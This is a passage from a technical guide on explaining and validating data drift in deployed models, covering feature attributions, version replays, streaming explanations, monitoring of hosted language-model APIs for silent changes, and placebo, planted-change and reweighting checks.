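Before the change, both attributions average 0. Afterwards, 40 percent of patients are emergencies, so the mean attribution of "emergency" is 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4. The mean for "over 65" stays at 0. The average score rises from 0.9 to 1.3, and the increase in the "emergency" attribution accounts for the whole rise.

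The averages $\mu_j$ must come from the earlier period in both calculations. If the software recomputes them from the new patients, the mean attribution of every feature in this score is always 0, so the rise disappears.

Attributions that come from a fixed function of the features cannot contain more information about a record's date than the features do. They do have other advantages. They are in the units of the model's output, so the analyst can see that the drift added 0.4 points to the average score. They also filter out irrelevant changes. If the model never uses postcodes, a change in postcodes has an attribution of zero. (This holds for attributions that fill in missing features independently of the known ones. Versions that respect correlations can credit "ambulance" with part of a prediction even if the model uses only "emergency admission".)

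A change in how features vary together can also show up in the attributions of each feature separately. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 cases with two independent features and another 50,000 in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature separately found no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The team had trained a model to predict the product of the two features, and the p-values for both features' attributions were below $10^{-147}$. If both features average 0, the attribution of each is half the product $x_1x_2$. The correlation raises the average product from 0 to 0.2, so each feature's mean attribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

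The hospital's score contains no such product, so each feature's attribution is only a rescaled copy of that feature. Comparing the attributions one at a time therefore misses the same changes as single-feature tests, and it would not show that the extra emergency patients were all over 65. Mougan and colleagues' classifier would not help either, because it is linear. Like the earlier logistic regression, it would wrongly associate younger emergency patients most strongly with the later period.

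Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, simulates a gradual increase in the correlation between two features. The explanation-shift score closely followed this increase, with a correlation of 0.99. The figure was 0.96 for a classifier on the predictions, but only 0.18 for one on the raw features. That low figure may be due more to the type of classifier than to the features, because a linear classifier cannot detect a changed correlation in raw data.

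On census records, explanation shift lost its advantage over simple methods. As people from an ethnic group absent from the training data made up a growing share of the new records, explanation shift correlated with that share at 0.98, and single-feature tests on the inputs correlated at 0.99. These correlations measure how steadily a score rises but don't show how soon it would raise an alarm.

The better argument for explanation shift is that its result depends on the model. The thesis trained models on Californian records from 2014 and applied them to every state's records from 2018. For income, Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of the feature "place of birth". For employment, Puerto Rico again differed most, but because of citizenship and military service. For long commutes, Kansas differed most. A time model on the raw features cannot make these distinctions, because it does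 not take into account what the deployed model predicts.

### Why attributions cannot reveal outcome drift

The attribution formula does not use the true outcome. A younger planned patient has attributions of −0.4 and −0.5 both before and after the change, so the model's additional mistakes about these patients do not affect the distribution of attributions.

The thesis states this limit as a negative result. In its example, the outcome depends on two features with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the drift swaps the weights. The distributions of the inputs and of the outcomes stay the same, and so do the old model's attributions, although its predictions may now be badly wrong.

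The limit also affects how to read the Puerto Rico result. Liu and colleagues attributed 89 percent of their income model's loss of accuracy there to outcome drift. "Place of birth" may correctly describe how the inputs to such a model differ between California and Puerto Rico, but it would be a mistake to present it as the reason for most of the errors.

Once outcomes are available, an analyst can train a second model on the new records and compare its attributions with the old model's. In the thesis's simulation, the outcome changed from $x_1^2x_2$ to $x_1x_2^2$, plus noise. The distributions of the inputs, the outcomes and the two models' predictions did not differ detectably, but those of the attributions did.

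### Running old and new versions on the same cases

When the model and its inputs may both have changed, an analyst can separate the two effects by running each version of the model on the cases from each period. Suppose an update to the hospital's software raises the points for an emergency from 2 to 3 at about the time the mix of patients changes. The table shows the average score.

| | Earlier patients | Later patients |
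|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| New version | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The hospital sees a rise from 0.9 to 1.7 points. Running the new version on the earlier patients shows that the update alone adds 0.2 points, and running the old version on the later patients shows that the new mix of patients alone adds 0.4. The remaining 0.2 arises only when both change, because the new version gives each of the extra emergencies an extra point. This remainder can be divided between the two causes by convention, like the disputed part of the added error, but the calculation here doesn't require outcomes, whereas the one for added error does.

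The analyst has to store complete inputs as the model received them, including missing values and any facts the software looked up at the time. If the hospital stores only patient numbers and retrieves the features later, a record corrected in the meantime will look like a change in the model.

The mean absolute difference between the two versions' outputs is more informative about individual cases than the difference between their average outputs, because increases and decreases can cancel in the averages. If the hospital's model output probabilities and were retrained on the later records, its estimate would move by 10 percentage points for younger planned patients and stay the same for everyone else. Younger planned patients make up 800 of the 2,000 patients, so the mean absolute difference would be 0.04, equal to the outcome drift by Webb and colleagues' measure. Comparing the two versions'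 yes/no answers would show no difference.

Retraining also changes a model by chance. An analyst can estimate how much by training two models on different samples from the same period and measuring how far they disagree. If the old and new versions differ by no more than this, the difference needs no explanation.

The analyst also has to compare feature importance on the same cases. For example, the original score gives 2 points for an emergency. If nobody updates the score, shuffling "emergency" among the earlier patients changes the result for 32 percent of them. Shuffling it among the later patients changes the result for 48 percent, because emergencies are more common. The model appears to rely on the feature 50 percent more than before, although its function is the same.

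### Explanations for models that keep learning

Some models update themselves after every case, so there are no clearly separate versions to compare. Explaining the model after each update would take a lot of computation and produce more explanations than anyone would read. It is more useful to wait until accuracy changes noticeably, use stored cases to check that the current model's predictions differ from those of an earlier copy, and only then report how each feature's importance has changed.

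Between reports, software can update explanations as new cases arrive. *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, shows that the running average used in iPFI also works for other explanations, with only the quantity contributed by each new case changing. Two of these explanations, SAGE and partial dependence, describe different aspects of the model.

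*SAGE* divides up the model's total advantage, which is its error when it gives everyone the average prediction minus its error when it uses all the features. Each feature's share is a Shapley value, so the shares add up to exactly the total, which permutation importances aren't guaranteed to do. For the hospital's ideal time model, the permutation importances of "emergency" (0.040 in mean squared error) and "over 65" (0.019) add up to 0.059, nearly three times the total advantage of 0.0208. The SAGE values are 0.0165 and 0.0043, which add up to the total.

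The streaming version, *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023), puts the features in a random order for each new case. Starting from the average prediction, it reveals the case's values one at a time in that order, fills in the others from stored cases, and records how much each revealed value lowers the error. It then updates the running averages with these reductions.

The stored values can come from any recent case (independent draws) or only from cases that resemble the new one in the features already revealed (matched draws). For matched draws, iSAGE trains a small decision tree for each feature and keeps recent cases in its leaves. This avoids impossible combinations of feature values. However, as the framework paper notes, matched draws make the explanation depend on the data distribution, while independent draws show the structure of the model. An analyst who wants to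 know whether the model's function changed should therefore use independent draws.

A *partial dependence curve* shows the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size. For each possible value of the feature, it gives the average prediction if every case had that value. *iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) maintains such a curve on a data stream by averaging the curves of individual cases, with more weight on recent ones. It also updates the range of values the curve covers. In the paper's artificial example, the curve for salary is flat at first because salary does not affect the outcome. Its shape changes after outcome drift, and it moves to a new range of salaries after input drift.

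Input drift can change a curve's height or shape without changing its range, so a new shape does not always mean outcome drift. Before the change, the hospital's original score would average 0.4 if nobody were over 65 and 1.4 if everybody were. Afterwards, these averages are 0.8 and 1.8. The whole curve has risen, although the function and the range of ages are the same. If the score gave an extra point to emergency patients over 65, the gap between the two ends would also grow, from 1.2 to 1.4. An analyst who sees a curve change should recompute it for both versions of the model on one fixed set of cases before concluding that the model has learned something new.

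The stream of explanations from a learning model can also be used to detect where the data changed, as in *Visualization and Concept Drift Detection Using Explanations of Incremental Models*. This works only as far as the model learns from the drift. The change will appear late in the explanations if the model learns slowly, and may never appear if the model cannot represent it.

### Counterfactuals for groups

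An importance score cannot show that a model now treats one group of cases in the opposite way. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* addresses this by comparing the deployed model's counterfactuals before and after it adapts to a drift. Each counterfactual alters a case to change its predicted outcome, not its predicted date as in the time model's counterfactuals described earlier.

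The method first finds a counterfactual for every case, meaning an alteration that would change the model's prediction. It then repeatedly merges the groups whose cases and alterations are most alike, until a chosen number of groups remains for each predicted class. Each group has a centre and one shared alteration, such as "raise the first feature by 0.3". The analyst matches each old group to the new group with the nearest centre and checks whether the centre or the alteration has changed.

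The paper combines this explanation layer with two others. The data layer compares the average of each feature within each class. The model layer measures the mean absolute difference between the old and retrained models' predictions on the cases from both periods. The team tried all three on artificial data with two features and a few well-separated clusters.

| Planted change | Disagreement between models | What the group counterfactuals showed |
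|---|---|---|
| One cluster disappears | About 0 | One group gone, moderate changes in the other alterations |
| Two clusters swap their classes | About 0.5 | Two centres exchanged, alterations reversed |
| Some clusters move and the boundary changes | 0.1 | One group moved and its alteration turned, another group gone |

The first row shows that disagreement between models is not enough to detect every drift. Retraining changed hardly any predictions, so the model layer did not detect a drift that removed an entire kind of case. The paper concludes from the altered counterfactuals that the model's logic had nevertheless shifted, but counterfactuals can change even when the model does not. The method looks for them in regions where many cases lie, so the nearest realistic alternative can change when a cluster disappears. Computing both models' counterfactuals on the same data could test the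 paper's interpretation.

In the second test, the paper credits the counterfactuals with showing that the classes had swapped labels rather than moved. A simpler check of each feature's average over both classes together would have been enough. These averages stayed at 0.5 because the inputs had not changed, and unchanged inputs combined with strong disagreement between models already point to outcome drift. The data layer measured only the averages within each class, which changed a great deal.

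The third test is the most favourable to the method, because it revealed details that two numbers for the whole dataset could not have conveyed. The local disagreement was 0.32 in one group and zero elsewhere, and the counterfactuals showed that this group had moved and now needed a different alteration.

These examples use tidy data, and the paper acknowledges that the grouping may fail where cases form no clear clusters. The team's original counterfactual method gave noticeably different groups with different random seeds, so they replaced it with a more stable one. Anyone who uses the approach should first run it twice on the same period, since any difference between those two runs is noise.

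### Language models behind a provider's interface

Many organisations use a language model that another company runs, through an API that lets their software send requests and receive answers. They cannot inspect the model and often cannot keep an old version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists many ways such a model can change, including further training, storing its weights with less precision, and new standing instructions that precede every request. Users' requests may change at the same time.

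The basic check is still to replay stored requests. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The analyst has to send each request many times and compare the answers from before and after. Repeating the whole replay after a short interval also helps, because it shows how much the results vary without a known change.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this with a simulated investment task. The model decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. Every request contained the same business pitch, and the founders differed only in their university and their name, including the gender and origin associated with it. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025, then repeated them a year later and again five weeks after that. The requests cover every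 combination of these attributes equally often, so each attribute's effect can be estimated separately. This method measures how the model uses its features without access to its weights. The table gives five of the nine effects, each as a difference in the amount invested divided by the standard deviation.

| Effect | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
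| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so the pattern as a whole had changed. But Facchini used only 36 names, and no individual change remained significant once the analysis allowed for differences between names and for the number of tests. Still, the premium for elite universities shrank over the year by about ten times as much as it moved in the five-week comparison, which suggests that the drop was more than noise.

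The request files from the two years are identical byte for byte, so the requests did not cause the change. Facchini could not determine what OpenAI had changed. The answers would look the same whether OpenAI had altered the hardware and software that run the model or substituted another model under the same name. The 2025 records also lack the version label that OpenAI returned. According to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can affect outputs, but no document links such a change to this case.

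Facchini's other results show how easily one can misread a comparison like this:

- The elite premium of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by half in five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so Facchini treats the fall as instability.
- Between two versions of Mistral Large, the premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations while the gap in euros shrank slightly. The newer model's amounts varied much less, which made the same sort of gap look larger.
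- DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in how often it funded the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An analyst who tracked only the amounts among funded founders would have reported that the preference had weakened.

Replaying thousands of requests is too expensive to do every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives a cheaper method for providers that return the probabilities of the most likely next words. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word), and averages the log probabilities over repeated requests. A permutation test then compares the averages from two periods. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on 290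 slightly modified models, the method distinguished modified models from the originals with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a small mathematics exam that costs $332 a year.

The team monitored 189 model endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be stable. The team found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but its observations ended in December 2025, so they do not contradict Facchini's.

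The true number of changes at these endpoints is unknown. Chauvin and colleagues set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and of the four providers they asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, returned the probabilities it needs. A shift in the response to "x" does not show whether the model has become worse at anything, so the method is best used to trigger a replay of real requests.

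Where a provider returns only text, *You've Changed* (2025) tests simple properties of the answers, such as length and the share of long words. An analyst should apply such tests only to repeated requests, because a rise in average answer length on everyday traffic could just mean that users had begun to ask longer questions.

All these methods hold the requests fixed, so they cannot show how much of a change in everyday answers comes from the users. An organisation that kept its old requests and answers can estimate this even after the provider has retired the old version. Suppose the hospital can no longer run the old version, and so cannot compute the 1.3 in its table of scores. The stored results give 0.9, replaying the earlier cases through the new version gives 1.1, and current use gives 1.7. The new model therefore accounts for 0.2 of the rise and the new cases for 0.6. Without the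 1.3, the analyst cannot do the calculation in the other order, which would have shown that 0.2 of those 0.6 points depends on both changes.

For a language model, the replay has to include the standing instructions, any retrieved documents and the settings, and run through the same product that users see. According to Chauvin and colleagues, in three incidents in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X got a model with modified standing instructions. A replay through a separate API might not have shown those changes. A replay from a single account can also miss a change that reaches only some users, as happened with Claude Code in 2026.

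The analyst has to save the old model version's answers in advance, because the provider may retire that version at short notice. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' warning before they retire a generally available model. In the two cases where a promise could be checked, users got three months instead of six. The version of GPT-4.1 in the study is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

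In conversations, it is harder to separate changes in the model from changes in its users. If a new version gives vaguer answers, people will ask more follow-up questions, which will appear in the records as a change in the requests. Comparing only the first message of each conversation reduces this problem, though users who have learned what the new version does badly may word their first message differently too.

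## Testing whether an explanation is correct

A model-based explanation of drift can be wrong because the time model did not capture the drift or because the explanation does not reflect the time model. Hinder and colleagues draw their framework as a chain that links the drift to the time model and the time model to the explanation.

An explanation can be wrong because the time model it describes is wrong about the drift. The logistic regression fitted to the hospital's records assigns 60 percent of patients to the correct period, as many as the ideal model, but it associates younger emergency patients with the later period although their number never changed. A perfectly faithful explanation of this model would repeat the mistake. An explanation can also misrepresent a good time model. For example, if a decision tree's probabilities depend on age but its yes/no answers don't, permutation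 importance based on accuracy gives age a score of zero.

No single test covers both links. The table lists six checks in a sensible order.

| Check | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out performance | The time model has learned a real difference | How much of the difference it missed |
| Placebo run | The procedure finds less when nothing has changed | Whether each named feature changed |
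| Repetition | The result does not depend on one sample, seed or type of model | Errors that all the runs share |
| Agreement between explanation methods | The result is not peculiar to one method | Errors in the time model itself |
| Planted changes | The procedure can find changes of this kind | Whether the real change is of this kind |
| Removal or reversal | The named change accounts for all the drift that a new time model can find | Why the change happened |

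### Held-out performance gives a lower bound

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, compare road tests of self-driving cars, where one version of the software may look better only because it met easier traffic. They point out that a classifier's accuracy $a$ limits the total variation distance $\sigma$ from one side only:

$$\sigma \ge 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right).$$

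A better classifier might find a larger difference, so a poor score never proves that little has changed.

The accuracy is an estimate, and an unlucky set of $n$ held-out cases can make it too high. To allow for this, one can subtract a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the result is still too high. Suppose the hospital's time model scores 60 percent and the analyst accepts a risk of 5 percent. With 2,000 held-out cases, the lower bound on the distance is 0.145, not far below the true 0.2. With 120 cases, the margin is larger than the gain over chance, so the lower bound is zero.

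### Placebo runs

A placebo run repeats the analysis on data in which the dates carry no information. The simplest version shuffles the "before" and "after" labels among the records. The analyst repeats every step that used the labels, including any search for the best model or the best split, and records the performance and the explanation. After a few hundred shuffles, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$, where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number in which performance was at least as good as with the real labels. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.005.

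The same procedure works for measures other than accuracy. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* suggests the variance of the predicted probabilities, which would be zero for an ideal model if there were no drift. A real model's probabilities vary a little even without drift because it overfits, but the models trained on shuffled labels overfit too, so the comparison remains fair.

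When the measure is accuracy on $n$ independent held-out cases, the analyst can calculate the spread of placebo results in advance. Chance accuracy has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab use in their test.

| Held-out cases | Standard deviation of chance accuracy | Accuracy that 5% of placebo runs exceed | Distance of 60% from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 51.8% | 8.9 standard deviations |
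| 120 | 4.6 points | 57.5% | 2.2 standard deviations |

A result of 60 percent is decisive with 2,000 cases, but with 120, about one placebo run in 55 would reach it by luck. Such a result would pass an ordinary significance test, but it is weak evidence if the analyst has tried several models or change points, because ten independent attempts have about a 17 percent chance of producing at least one by luck.

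Shuffling makes the test too easy if neighbouring records resemble each other. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) distinguishes observations that depend on earlier observations from observations whose distribution depends on time. Only dependence on time is drift in the usual sense, but both kinds of dependence can help a model estimate when a record was collected. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a time series in which any two separate windows have statistically different distributions. This does not necessarily mean that anything else about the data has changed.

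Suppose the 2,000 held-out cases are sensor readings that come in 200 runs of ten nearly identical values. They contain about as much information as 200 independent cases, so chance accuracy varies by 3.5 points, but shuffling the labels of single readings would still give an estimate of 1.1 points. The analyst can shuffle the labels of whole runs instead, or use a second kind of placebo, which compares two real periods that should be alike, such as two uneventful months. If a time model tells those periods apart with 56 percent accuracy, 60 percent accuracy across the suspected change is much weaker evidence of a real change.

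A single comparison without an alarm isn't enough to establish a false-alarm rate. Oda observed no false alarms in 40 runs of a drift monitor, but the true rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. Oda also tried to tune another monitor, WATCH, to raise no alarms on artificial streams without drift. On two of five new streams of the same kind, WATCH raised alarms at every threshold tried.

### A significant model and insignificant features

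A decisive placebo test is evidence that something changed, but not that every feature on the list did. If two of a factory's 200 sensors break, a time model may predict almost perfectly when readings were taken, but its importance ranking will still include the other 198 sensors. Testing those at the 5 percent level would flag about ten of them by chance.

The placebo runs can supply a stricter threshold. The analyst records the highest importance of any feature in each run, then names only the features whose real importance exceeds that maximum in at least 95 percent of the runs. If nothing has changed, the chance of naming even one feature is about 5 percent. The threshold is only approximate once some features have changed, because a model that learns real drift may use the unchanged features differently.

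Analysts can test a doubtful feature separately. To find out whether "ambulance" adds anything to the hospital's explanation, they can shuffle its values among patients of the same age group and type of admission, then retrain the time model. The model's performance stays the same, because ambulance use changed only as a result of the rise in emergencies.

*AICO* (2025) tried a formal test for single features on simulated data with 500,000 test cases. The test identified the features that affected the outcome and only occasionally flagged irrelevant ones. But a classifier can give weight to an irrelevant feature because of chance patterns in its training data, and the feature may then be significant in a test of that classifier.

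### Repeating the analysis

Lu, Wang and colleagues split the variation in measured accuracy into two parts. If $G$ is the classifier that one training run happens to produce, $a(G)$ its true accuracy and $\hat a$ its measured accuracy, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat a\mid G)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(a(G)\big).$$

Test results vary partly because of the choice of test cases and partly because of training. When ten models trained with different random seeds are tested on the same held-out records, their results differ only because of training, so close agreement among them doesn't rule out a lucky test set. The analyst should also draw new training and test sets, keeping all of a patient's visits in the same set.

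A method that performs well on average can still do badly on a single run. When Hinder and colleagues shuffled one feature's values in their 2023 experiments, a random forest with permutation importance scored an average ROC-AUC of 0.84, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.26. Many rankings must have been close to perfect and others little better than chance.

The type of model also matters. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three drift detectors on the same artificial stream, changing only the classifier whose errors the detectors monitored. The score in the table is higher when false alarms are further apart, and lower when detection takes longer or more drifts are missed.

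| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM was the best drift detector with one classifier and by far the worst with another. These results concern detection, but they are a good reason to distrust an explanation that appears with only one type of time model.

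Stability is only limited evidence that an explanation is correct. More data would make the hospital's logistic regression more consistent from run to run, but it would still associate the wrong patients with the later period. Conversely, an explanation may be unstable because several versions of it are equally good.

### Correlated features and disagreement between methods

Correlated features often cause this instability. Suppose the hospital's records contain an exact copy of "emergency admission" under another name. One decision tree may use the original and the next may use the copy, so the top feature changes with the random seed even though the drift is the same.

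A different problem arises when a model uses both emergency columns, because shuffling them one at a time understates their importance. When the ideal time model used only one of them, shuffling "emergency" raised its mean squared error by 0.040, and shuffling "over 65" raised it by 0.019. If the model instead averages two predictions, one based on each emergency column, shuffling one of these columns moves the average only half as far. Because the error is squared, it rises by a quarter as much, or 0.010. Shuffling "over 65" still raises it by 0.019, so age now looks more important than either record of emergencies. Shuffling the two emergency columns together restores the 0.040, so it is best to find groups of strongly correlated features first and measure the importance of each group.

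Comparing explanation methods can expose such problems if the methods answer the same question. Methods that answer different questions can give different results that are all correct, as they do for the hospital: single-feature tests identify only "emergency admission", permutation importance also identifies age, and the causal graph shows that the change in emergencies depends on age.

Agreement between explanation methods is not evidence that the model matches reality. In the hospital's logistic regression, permutation importance, SAGE and the model's own weights would all make age look nearly irrelevant because the model barely uses it, even though age does matter for the patients.

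A more direct test of the second link is to alter the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the time model's prediction changes. Altering the same number of randomly chosen features gives a baseline. If the prediction changes no more than it does in the baseline, the explanation does not describe the model.

### Planted changes and the realism of benchmarks

An analyst can also test the procedure on a known change by taking data from a period without drift, splitting it in two, altering a chosen feature in one half and checking whether the full analysis identifies the alteration. The planted change should resemble the suspected one in size and kind, since methods that easily find a shift in a sensor's readings can miss a changed correlation.

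Published benchmarks rest on the same idea, and most use artificial data. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) explains that researchers rely on generated streams because they can choose when the change happens, even though such streams may not represent real data reliably. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* gives the same reason and adds that drift in real streams can be noisy and hard to identify.

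Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, offer a compromise by planting changes in seven real datasets. Their procedure is:

1. Shuffle the records to remove any drift already present.
2. Choose a random starting point between 50 and 80 percent of the way through.
3. From there on, apply one of four changes, either suddenly or gradually: thin out one class, relabel one class, reorder the features, or drop cases with a high value of one feature.
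4. Repeat this 50 times for each dataset and type of change.

Which method performs best depends largely on the kind of change used in the test. In a comparison of 14 detectors, one monitored only the features. It ranked first on every dataset when the features suddenly changed places, but its average rank was 13.1 when one class suddenly got a new label. Reordering features is also an odd kind of drift. It could put the hospital's blood-pressure readings in the age column, which a software fault might do but a change in patients could not.

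The shuffling in the first step keeps the realistic relations between features but destroys seasons, trends and dependence between neighbouring records, as the team acknowledges. Those are common causes of false alarms, so real false-alarm rates are probably higher than in such tests. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* instead uses a generator, CaDrift, that changes chosen mechanisms in a causal graph and adds seasonal patterns and noise that carries over from one record to the next. Researchers can use it to test whether a method mistakes a season for drift, but the mechanisms are still invented.

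Benchmarks also tend to separate input drift from outcome drift more cleanly than real data do. Oda's artificial streams each contain at most one kind, but on INSECTS, a real stream with five documented changes, Oda's method found both kinds at every change. Artificial and real data can even lead to opposite conclusions. In the experiments of Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues, outcome drift was more harmful than input drift on artificial streams, but for most models this was not true on real streams.

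Nobody knows exactly when drift occurred in real streams, so some studies judge a detector by whether retraining after its alarms improves accuracy. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013) shows why this fails on a dataset of electricity prices that over 40 drift experiments had used. Successive outcomes in this dataset tend to be alike, so a classifier restarted on the latest data does well, and raising more alarms at random increases accuracy. Similarly, a successful repair, such as those SGShift achieved, does not prove that the explanation identified the features that changed.

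### Removing or reversing the named change

If an explanation is complete, undoing the change it describes should make the drift disappear. When the explanation is a region, the analyst can set aside the cases in it and train a new time model on the rest. Without the over-65s, the best possible accuracy on the hospital's inputs is 50 percent, as expected when no drift remains.

When the explanation is a list of features, testing it by deleting those features can make a relevant feature look irrelevant or a complete explanation look incomplete. Deleting only "over 65" leaves the best accuracy at 60 percent, which wrongly suggests that age played no part. Deleting both "over 65" and "emergency" leaves "ambulance", which still assigns 56.5 percent of patients to the correct period and wrongly suggests that the explanation missed something.

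Reweighting avoids both errors. Lu, Wang and colleagues give each earlier record in an affected group $k$ the weight $q_k/p_k$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the group's shares of the earlier and later records. They cap very large weights and do not reweight records outside the affected groups. They use the weights to make road tests comparable, but the same weights can test an explanation. The table shows this test for two explanations of the hospital's drift.

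| Group | Later patients | Earlier patients, reweighted by admission | Earlier patients, reweighted by age and admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, planned | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Younger, emergency | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Older, planned | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Older, emergency | 300 | 200 | 300 |

Reweighting by admission alone corresponds to the explanation "emergencies became twice as common". It makes the total number of emergencies match, but the distance between the two periods is still ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. A new time model could assign 60 percent of patients to the correct period, the same as before. Reweighting by age and admission together removes the whole difference, and the share of ambulance arrivals then matches too.

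The analyst should compute the weights on one half of the records and test them on the other, because weights computed from the test records force the group sizes to match. Unequal weights also reduce precision. Here, 1,000 reweighted patients provide about as much information as 667 ordinary ones, so a new time model might miss some remaining drift. Passing the test doesn't show that the explanation is as short as possible, since reweighting by every recorded feature would also pass. The analyst can check whether each named feature is needed by leaving them out one at a time.

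If the records include outcomes, some drift remains even after a correct reversal, because the outcomes of younger planned patients changed. A time model could reach 52 percent accuracy, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 2,000 held-out cases.

### Drift that escapes the comparison

All these checks start from a drift that the time model has found. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, study drift that a comparison of two windows cannot find at all. Let the data follow a mixture of two distributions,

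$$P_t = f(t)\,A + \big(1-f(t)\big)\,B .$$

The records in a window then follow the same mixture, with $f(t)$ replaced by its average over the window. If $f$ has the same average in both windows, the pooled records have the same distribution in both, however much $f$ varies within each window, so no statistical test or time model can use them to tell the windows apart.

Such drift can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the hospital has its old mix of patients from Monday to Friday and its new mix at weekends. Any two whole weeks then look the same, even though the mix changes twice a week.

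The team tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 cases, with 500 runs for each setting, and recorded the smallest p-value a detector found in each stream. For a periodic stream, this value lay between 0.28 and 0.63 in the middle 80 percent of runs when the reference was the first 100 cases. When the reference was the first 150 cases, it was 0.00. Comparing windows of several lengths is therefore an easy precaution, because drift then goes undetected only if it balances out in all of them. According to the team, methods that look for any change within a single stretch of data don't have this weakness.

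An operator can use the same theory to stop a detector from flagging expected changes. In simulated water-pressure data, a detector using one-day windows flagged weekends. With one-week windows, the weekly cycle cancelled out and the detector mainly flagged the leak.

### Do explanations stay faithful as the inputs move?

An explanation that fits a model's decisions today may fit them less well next month. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi tested this on the transaction data in which the inputs drifted but the relation between inputs and fraud apparently did not. The paper tests explanations of a deployed model, not of a time model, but the same test would work for either.

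The deployed model was an Isolation Forest, which cuts up the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to cases that can be isolated with few cuts. The ExIFFI method derives each feature's importance from the cuts that lead to a case. Ozechi trained one forest on the first 60 percent of the transactions and one on each of four later windows of 59,054 transactions. The test replaces a transaction's five most important features with their medians from the first period and measures the relative change in the anomaly score. A large change means the features ranked as most important do affect the decision.

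The explanations identified features that affect the score better than chance would. Replacing the most important feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and with 20 features the ratio was 12.2. But the effect of the top five features shrank over time.

| Forest trained on | Score change in window 1 | Score change in window 4 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% | 3.49% | 3.17% | 9.1% |
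| Window 1 | 3.28% | 2.93% | 10.7% |
| Window 2 | 3.35% | 3.04% | 9.2% |
| Window 3 | 3.14% | 3.03% | 3.5% |
| Window 4 | 3.06% | 2.89% | 5.6% |

Ozechi concludes that explanations lose fidelity under input drift, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. If fidelity fell as the data moved away from a forest's training data, the forest trained on window 4 should have its highest figure on that window, but its figure is lowest there. The later transactions seem to make the top five features less influential in every forest. In the first forest, these features' share of the total importance also fell, from 0.18 to 0.17. An explanation that correctly reflects a decision spread over more features would do worse on this test without being less faithful.

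The results on updated models are more useful in practice. Ozechi retrained the forest on all the data up to each window and tested the first forest's explanations on the retrained one. The first forest's top five features moved the retrained forest's score 72 to 77 percent as far as the retrained forest's own top five did, and about 14 to 16 times as far as random features did. The gap between the two top fives did not widen over the four windows. Some of that gap may not be due to drift, because two forests trained on the same data with different seeds would also differ. Comparing two such forests would show how large that difference is.

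Ozechi recommends monitoring fidelity separately from accuracy. However, the first forest's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same windows in which fidelity fell, so the case for this is weaker than it would be if detection had stayed steady. The study also covers only one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method. Its advice to produce new explanations after every model update is still sound, because an old explanation describes a model that is no longer in use.

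## Deciding whether the model can still be trusted

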